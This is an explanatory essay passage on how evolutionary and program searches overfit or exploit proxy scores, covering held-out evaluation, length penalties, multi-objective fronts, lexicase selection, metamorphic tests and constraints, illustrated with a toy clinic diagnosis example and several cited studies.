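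However, Kramár and colleagues explain in an appendix that AlphaEvolve's validation error included some long prompts, which the rest of the study used only for testing. AlphaEvolve didn't train probes on these prompts, but it favoured designs that handled them well. The results therefore show that the search can solve a problem included in its score, but they are much weaker evidence that its designs would cope with a change nobody had thought of.

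The researchers argue that this didn't significantly contaminate the results, because the evolved design also did well with a different language model and other data. In that experiment, the training and test data came from the same source, and the evolved design had the same median AUC (0.98) as the attention probe the search started from. Its advantage disappeared when there was no shift between training and test data, which suggests that the search had mainly improved how the design handled long prompts.

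A person could also find a good design without the search. The researchers' own best probes did about as well as AlphaEvolve's, with no statistically significant differences between them. Training the attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with short searches and tracking measures that the search doesn't optimise. Before starting a longer search in their own work, they investigated why those measures lagged behind the optimised score. Using held-out data this way to find faults in the set-up is more informative than a single score at the end. But each time the designer corrects a fault it reveals, the held-out data becomes less independent.

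### Mistakes that every split shares

A random split divides one collection of records into parts that differ only by chance. The held-out score therefore estimates P(r), the rule's average score on the population those records represent. It can reveal a large sampling gap, S(r) − P(r), but not the specification gap, P(r) − V(r), because it doesn't measure V(r), the rule's worth to the clinic.

Held-out evaluation can miss a wrong choice of metric. In *TabBioMed*, Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026) compared 23 kinds of model on biomedical data, including 48 datasets with two classes. On the same test cases, ranking the models by log loss instead of AUC changed the top model on 28 of the 48 datasets. Ranking them by calibration error, which measures whether events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, changed it on 44.

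Some of these changes are probably noise, because the leading models were often nearly equal. But the average rankings also changed, and the model with the best average rank by calibration error was one of the worst by AUC. Doctors need a good ranking to decide which patient to see first, but they need accurate probabilities to tell patients their risk. The test cases can show which model is best by either metric, but not which metric the clinic should use.

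A wrong label is harder to notice, because it affects every metric. Suppose the recorded diagnosis is wrong for 8% of patients, and a rule reproduces the recorded diagnoses perfectly. The rule scores 100% on the training, validation and test sets, and it would score 100% on another 10,000 patients with diagnoses from the same source. If independent specialists re-examine 200 patients, they should find about 16 mistakes.

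## Which changes to the objective have helped?

More testing cannot fix a score that measures the wrong thing, so designers also change what the search maximises. They have penalised rules for their length, kept several scores separate instead of adding them up, judged parents on one case at a time, and rejected rules that contradict known facts. Penalising length mainly targets the sampling gap, while rejecting rules that contradict known facts mainly targets the specification gap.

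### Charging a rule for its length

A simple form of parsimony pressure subtracts a penalty for each condition:

fitness = accuracy − λ × number of conditions.

If λ is one percentage point, a three-condition rule beats a one-condition rule only if it is more than two points more accurate.

The case for a penalty comes from counting. The toy clinic grammar has 12 rules with one condition and 6,912 with three, so luck has far more chances to produce a high-scoring long rule. The union bound can take this into account. The earlier version gives every rule an equal share of the 5% risk of error, but the shares may be unequal as long as they add up to 5%. A program that picks grammar options at random produces any particular one-condition rule with probability 1/36 (one option in three, then in two, two and three), and any particular k-condition rule with probability 1/36ᵏ. These probabilities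 add up to 1 over all the rules, so they can set the shares. With probability at least 95%, no k-condition rule's score is then off by more than

t(k) = √( (ln 40 + k ln 36) / (2n) ).

For 200 patients, t(k) is 13.5 points for one condition, 19 for three and 31 for ten. A one-condition rule that scores 85% is therefore guaranteed to be right for at least 71.5% of the population, while a ten-condition rule that scores 95% is guaranteed to be right for only about 64%. A search that maximises the score minus t(k) would choose the short rule and would not need a limit on length.

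The minimum description length principle sets the penalty in a similar way. The best rule is the one that gives the shortest description of the recorded diagnoses, measured as the bits needed to write down the rule plus the bits needed to list the patients it gets wrong. In the toy grammar, each condition takes about 5.2 bits (log₂ 36) to write down. Listing 30 mistakes among 200 patients takes about 118 bits. Correcting one mistake saves 2.5 bits and correcting two saves 5.1, so an extra condition has to correct at least three to be worth including.

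Both calculations account for luck in the sample but not for the rule's purpose. The new proxy is the rule's length, which depends on the grammar. In the clinic where patients are ill if their marker reading is above their age, the intended rule needs one condition if the grammar can compare the two numbers. If it can't, the best available rule needs five conditions and is right for 87.5% of patients, compared with 75% for "marker above 40". Any λ above about three percentage points per condition would make the search choose the less accurate rule.

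Experiments give more support to a mild preference for short rules than to a strong one. With parsimony pressure, Gagné and colleagues got much shorter classifiers with about the same accuracy. Sobania's programs did better on unseen cases when the search kept the smallest of several programs that were perfect on the training cases. Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, shrink each successful program without changing its behaviour on the training cases, because this improved results on unseen cases in earlier work.

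In all three of these experiments, the shorter expression did about as well as the longer one, or better, on the training cases. But length and accuracy can conflict, as in Janssen and Fürnkranz's single-rule tests, where exhaustive search for precision produced rules that were about 40% longer than those from greedy search and nearly four points more accurate on held-out cases. Length is useful for choosing between rules that score about the same, but a designer who gives up much accuracy for a shorter rule needs a reason other than generalisation, such as wanting doctors to be able to read it.

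### Keeping the scores apart

Multi-objective search scores each rule on several objectives separately and compares rules by Pareto dominance. One rule dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of rules that no other rule dominates.

The screening example, with 50 ill people among 1,000, can also be scored on two objectives, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of ill people the rule flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it does not flag. The table adds a clumsy rule to the broad and narrow ones.

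| | Ill people caught | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad rule | 40 of 50 | 80 | 80% | 91.6% |
| Narrow rule | 25 of 50 | 10 | 50% | 98.9% |
| Clumsy rule | 30 of 50 | 95 | 60% | 90.0% |

The broad rule dominates the clumsy one because it catches more ill people and raises fewer false alarms. Neither the broad nor the narrow rule dominates the other, so both are on the front. A rule can be on the front without being useful. The rule that never flags anyone is on it because its specificity is 100%, which none of the other rules here matches.

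If the clumsy rule raised only 48 false alarms, it would join the front, with a specificity of 94.9%, but no weighting of the two errors would make it the best choice. If a missed patient is as bad as c false alarms, the clumsy rule would beat the broad one only when c is below 3.2 and the narrow one only when c is above 7.6. The front is useful to a clinic that wants to see the possible trade-offs before choosing one, but a clinic that already knows its c can just minimise false alarms plus c times missed patients.

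Most of the relevant experiments treat accuracy on each class as a separate objective. *Semantics in Multi-objective Genetic Programming* (2021) does this for datasets in which the larger class is between three and 130 times the size of the smaller. In a doctoral thesis on unbalanced data, Bhowan compared the approach with ordinary genetic programming. An ordinary run returns one classifier, and the designer can change its trade-off between the classes only by moving its threshold. A multi-objective run returns a different classifier for each trade-off. One multi-objective run performed as well as several ordinary runs, and sometimes better.

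Bhowan also let the classifiers on a front vote. The group did better than its individual members, and a small subset could do as well as the whole group. Bhowan, Johnston and colleagues develop the same idea in *Evolving diverse ensembles using genetic programming*. With voting, the designer doesn't have to choose a single rule, but a doctor then has to check several formulas and how they combine, which loses part of the benefit of searching a grammar of readable rules.

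If the clinic wants one rule, the people who will deal with the consequences should choose it. They can choose on practical grounds. For example, the broad rule flags 120 people in every 1,000 and the narrow rule flags 35, so a clinic that can offer 60 follow-up appointments can use only the narrow one. They should look at validation scores, because every rule on the front got there by outperforming other rules on the training data, partly through luck.

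Adding objectives also makes dominance rarer. If two rules are equally likely to be better on each objective, and the objectives are independent, the chance that one rule dominates the other is 1/2 with two objectives but only 1/512 with ten. Nearly every candidate is then on the front, so dominance does little to help the search choose between them.

### Prediction against complexity

A front can also show how much less accurate a simpler program would be. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for Python programs that predict a player's next move in rock-paper-scissors. They had about 129,000 choices by 411 people playing against simple computer opponents, and 90,000 choices by each of four language models.

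One objective was the probability that a program assigned to the player's actual moves. Wang and colleagues measured it by two-fold cross-validation, which fits a program's parameters on one half of the data, scores the program on the other half and then swaps the halves. Random guessing scores one third. The other was low Halstead effort, a software-engineering estimate of how hard code is to understand, based on how many operators and operands it contains and how many of them are distinct.

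An earlier study measured simplicity with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for each parameter it fits to the data. Wang and colleagues explain that this would not have worked for them because all their programs had the same number of parameters and used the same data. Every program would have received the same penalty, however complex its code.

Many of the resulting programs predicted about equally well but differed in complexity, so Wang and colleagues picked the simplest program on the front that scored within 0.005 of the best evaluation score. The program for human players tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro also tracked which of the opponent's moves tended to follow which. When the researchers multiplied the game's payoffs by ten, the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.462, down from 0.491 on the original games,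 so it kept about four fifths of its advantage over random guessing.

The best-predicting programs beat a hand-designed model from behavioural game theory on all five datasets and did at least as well as a neural network. This comparison did not use the simplest programs. Wang and colleagues attribute the results against the neural network to cross-validated scoring and to the language model's way of writing code, so the experiment is weak evidence that the complexity score improved prediction. The score's clearer benefit was a program that people could read, with almost no loss of accuracy.

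Both objectives are still proxies. Halstead effort counts symbols, so a short call to an obscure library function scores as simple. A program can also predict a player's moves well without matching how the player decides, so Wang and colleagues treat their programs as hypotheses.

### Judging parents one case at a time

Averaging over cases hides which cases a rule gets right. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) describes this as a loss of the structure in the training data. Lexicase selection, one of the methods in Sobania's experiments, chooses parents without averaging. It takes the training cases in random order and keeps only the candidates that do best on each, until one is left. If the cases run out first, it picks one of the remaining candidates at random. It reshuffles the cases for each parent, so it selects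 different candidates at different times.

Suppose the pool holds the silent, broad and narrow rules from the screening example, and the broad rule flags everyone the narrow rule flags. If the first patient who separates the three rules is one of the 15 ill people whom only the broad rule catches, the broad rule wins immediately. If that patient is one of the 70 healthy people whom only the broad rule flags, the broad rule is eliminated, and the next patient on whom the other two disagree decides between them. Over all possible orders of the patients, the narrow rule wins 59% of the time, the silent rule 25% and the broad rule 16%.

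The broad rule has the lowest accuracy of the three, so a contest decided by accuracy would never select it. Under lexicase selection, it sometimes becomes a parent, and crossover can then combine its ability to find ill people with another rule's ability to avoid false alarms. The silent rule still wins more often than the broad one, because healthy people greatly outnumber ill ones. Lexicase selection helps preserve rules that do well on the minority class, but it doesn't set how heavily a missed patient should count.

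Helmuth and colleagues use the term "specialists" for candidates, like the broad rule, that do very well on some cases but have a poor total error. In one of their illustrations, a formula is almost exactly right on one input but fails to compute on another and receives a penalty error of a million. Its total error is very large, yet lexicase selection can still choose it if the input it gets almost exactly right comes first. Similarly, giving failed calculations the worst possible score stops the search from returning the clinic's formula with the faulty logarithm as the best, but lexicase selection can still breed from it.

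Helmuth and colleagues compared selection methods on eight programming tasks, with populations of 1,000. Lexicase selection took 7.9% of its parents from the half of the population with the worse total error. Tournament selection, which draws a few candidates and keeps the one with the lowest total error, took 3.3% from that half. On most of the tasks, lexicase selection almost never used more than a third of the training cases to choose a parent.

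To test whether the difference was a harmless side effect, they removed the candidates with the worst total error before each round of selection. Lexicase selection then solved fewer problems and kept less variety in the population. In a follow-up, Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2020) changed tournament selection so that it could choose specialists. The changed version did better than ordinary tournament selection but not as well as lexicase selection, so specialists explain part of lexicase selection's advantage but probably not all of it.

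Aenugu and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection in Learning Classifier Systems*, tried lexicase selection on classification. Their system evolves a set of if/then rules that vote on each case. They also introduced batch-lexicase selection, which judges rules on 100 cases at a time and keeps those that are right on at least about 90% of the cases they apply to. They compared both methods with tournament selection and with roulette-wheel selection, which picks parents with probability proportional to fitness, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

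In one test with 20 yes/no inputs, four inputs determined which of the other 16 gave the correct answer. The system trained on 2,000 of the roughly one million possible cases. Batch-lexicase selection was almost perfectly accurate on the test set, ahead of all the other methods, and used fewer rules. On an unbalanced dataset of car ratings, it was best when the system trained on 40% of the data, but tournament selection was slightly better on average with the full training set. Both forms of lexicase selection roughly doubled the training time.

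Plain lexicase selection did worst and roulette-wheel selection did best on a task with noisy inputs. The system had to recognise digits from the seven segments of an electronic display, and each segment had a 10% chance of being wrong. Aenugu and Spector point out that most rules for this task covered fewer than five cases. Lexicase selection drops a rule at the first case it doesn't cover, so the winner depended heavily on the order of the cases.

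Wrong labels cause a related problem. If 8% of the clinic's recorded diagnoses are wrong, a selection that uses five patients has a 34% chance of including at least one wrong diagnosis. A rule that classifies that patient correctly loses to any rule that repeats the mistake. One such case would barely change an average over 200 patients. Lexicase selection therefore adds the single case as a proxy, which is more informative than an average if the label is right but misleading if it is wrong.

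This weakness may also help explain why lexicase selection overfitted in Sobania's yes/no tasks. Batches seem to help in program synthesis too. In *Program Synthesis with Genetic Programming*, Sobania and Rothlauf (2022) found that small batches gave similar or better success on test cases, and that the programs often generalised better. For grammar-guided search, Schweim and Sobania (2022) recommend a variant that uses a sample of the training cases, and report that it often evolves smaller programs.

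### Relations that need no labels

A designer may know how two answers should be related without knowing either answer. For example, if a student's exam score goes up and nothing else changes, the grade shouldn't go down. This is a metamorphic relation, meaning a known relation between a program's outputs for related inputs. To test it, a computer runs the program on a random input, changes the input, runs the program again and compares the outputs. Nobody has to supply the correct grade, which avoids part of the oracle problem.

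Sobania, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *MTGP*, added such tests to a grammar-guided search with lexicase selection, which can treat a relation as just another case. They used three tasks, with two relations for each:

- Count Odds asks for the number of odd values in a list. Adding even numbers to the list must leave the answer unchanged, and adding odd numbers must increase it.
- Grade converts an exam score into a letter, given the thresholds. A higher score must not give a worse grade, and a lower score must not give a better one.
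- Small or Large labels numbers below 1,000 "small" and numbers from 2,000 upwards "large". A higher number must not get a lower label, nor a lower number a higher one.

The ordinary search used 25, 50 or 100 labelled cases. The new version used the same labelled cases plus enough metamorphic tests to bring the total to 200. The table shows how many of 100 runs produced a program that passed everything in training, and how many produced one that passed all 1,000 unseen cases.

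| Task | Labelled cases | Ordinary: training | Ordinary: unseen | With relations: training | With relations: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count Odds | 25 | 43 | 28 | 32 | 20 |
| Count Odds | 50 | 59 | 46 | 43 | 35 |
| Count Odds | 100 | 70 | 64 | 61 | 59 |
| Grade | 25 | 83 | 4 | 74 | 14 |
| Grade | 50 | 86 | 12 | 76 | 15 |
| Grade | 100 | 81 | 23 | 84 | 33 |
| Small or Large | 25 | 94 | 2 | 58 | 7 |
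| Small or Large | 50 | 79 | 11 | 77 | 25 |
| Small or Large | 100 | 91 | 35 | 86 | 29 |

Sobania and colleagues emphasise the generalisation rate, which is the number of runs that pass on unseen cases divided by the number that pass in training. It rose in seven of the nine settings. They argue that a user can see when a run fails in training and start another, but can't see when a program that passed in training is wrong. That is reasonable, but the ratio can rise while the search finds fewer correct programs. On Count Odds with 50 labelled cases, it rose from 78% to 81% although the number of fully correct programs fell from 46 to 35. The relations increased the number of correct programs in five of the nine settings, and some of the differences are small enough to be chance.

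Labelled cases also helped more than relation tests. With 200 labelled cases, the ordinary search solved Grade in 45 runs out of 100, compared with 14 for 25 labelled cases and 175 relation tests. Relation tests look most useful when added to all the labelled cases the designer can get. When Sobania and colleagues added 800 relation tests to the 200 labelled cases, the generalisation rate rose from 48% to 62% on both Grade and Small or Large.

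A program that gives every student a C passes every relation test for Grade, because its answer never moves in the wrong direction. With 175 such tests and 25 labelled cases, lexicase selection will often choose programs like this as parents. That may be one reason fewer runs passed in training, although Sobania and colleagues suggest that the relations were preventing overfitting.

### How a constraint removes the asthma rule

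The Grade relations are examples of monotonicity, which means that raising an input never moves the output in the wrong direction. Doctors can state similar constraints, such as that adding asthma to a pneumonia patient's history must never lower the predicted risk.

Suppose a search on the pneumonia records returns the rule "high-risk if the patient is over 65 AND has no asthma". Like the original asthma rule, it scores well even on held-out patients, because asthmatics in the records had received intensive care. To test the constraint, the program takes a 70-year-old without asthma, whom the rule classifies as high-risk, and changes the record to include asthma. The rule now classifies the patient as low-risk, so the search can reject the rule after a single comparison, without knowing any patient's outcome.

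Rejecting the rule lowers the best achievable score, because the pattern in the records is real. The constraint comes from medical knowledge rather than the hospital's outcomes, so it can contradict the labels, which is why it helps here.

Some constraints can go into the grammar itself. If the clinic deletes the option "marker below number", no rule, however long, can switch from "ill" to "well" because the marker reading is higher. The number of rules with up to three conditions falls from 7,212 to 3,087. With 200 patients, this lowers the union bound on the sampling gap only from 17.7 to 17.1 points, so the main benefit is excluding medically wrong rules.

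A constraint can also be wrong. If very high marker readings usually came from spoiled blood samples, the best rule would ignore those readings, and the clinic's constraint would have prevented the search from finding that rule.

### Searching for a counterexample

Testing random inputs can miss a violation. Błądek, Krawiec and Swan (2018) point out in *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming* that ordinary genetic programming can guarantee only that a program passes the tests it was given. Their method starts from a formal specification instead of examples. Once a candidate passes a set share of the tests collected so far, a solver tries to prove that it meets the specification for every possible input. If the proof fails, the solver returns an input on which the candidate is wrong, and the search adds that input to its tests.

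*Machine Learning and Formal Verification for Acquisition of Knowledge* (Błądek, 2022) reports that the method solved fewer whole-number arithmetic problems than established exact tools and took much longer, but did better than those tools on the harder problems that involved text. In both cases, its programs were often several times shorter. Counterexamples from the solver worked better than randomly generated ones, and lexicase selection worked much better than tournament selection.

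Most clinics could write only a partial specification of who is ill. Błądek adapted the method to searches for formulas that fit numerical data and satisfy constraints such as symmetry or monotonicity. The version that counted the constraints as part of a formula's fitness was by far the best of those tested at satisfying them, but its error on test data was slightly higher than the standard version's.

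Błądek then compared it with common machine-learning methods that learned from the data alone. Somewhat unexpectedly, the best of these satisfied more constraints on average. But the evolved formulas satisfied all the constraints at once clearly more often, which matters if a single violation can harm a patient. This shows that a good average over constraints can hide the same kind of failure as a good average over cases.

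The clinic doesn't need a solver to prove whether a rule in the toy grammar is monotone in the marker. Every rule treats patients between the same thresholds alike, so there are only four age bands and four marker bands. Leaving aside readings exactly on a threshold, 12 comparisons are enough, one for each of the three steps up the marker scale in each age band.

### When do several imperfect measures work together?

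Every remedy here adds another proxy, which a search can exploit too. The usual reply is that satisfying several imperfect measures at once is harder than satisfying one. If three measures each pass 10% of bad rules, and their errors are independent, one bad rule in 1,000 passes all three. In a search that scores 100,000 bad rules, about 100 would still pass on average.

Adding the measures together doesn't ensure that a rule satisfies each one. Suppose the fitness is accuracy minus one percentage point for each violated constraint, and the asthma rule is three points more accurate on the records than the best rule that obeys the constraint. The search returns the asthma rule because the three-point gain in accuracy exceeds the one-point penalty. To make a rule satisfy every measure, the designer has to make the search reject any rule that violates a constraint, or set a minimum for each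 score.

It also fails if one useless rule satisfies most of the measures. In the screening example, a rule that never flags anyone is 95% accurate, has perfect specificity, is monotone in every input and needs only two conditions. It scores close to the best possible on these four measures, and would also score well on a fifth or sixth of the same kind. Sensitivity reveals the problem because it measures the share of ill people flagged, which is zero for this rule.

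Measures that share a source of error are the hardest case. If the clinic computes sensitivity, specificity and cross-validated likelihood from the same diagnoses, a wrong diagnosis affects all three. Constraints can miss errors in a similar way. If a search rebuilds the asthma pattern from records of wheezing, the new rule satisfies the constraint on asthma, is short, and scores well on every measure that uses the recorded deaths. A label that also counts severe complications is more likely to reveal the problem.
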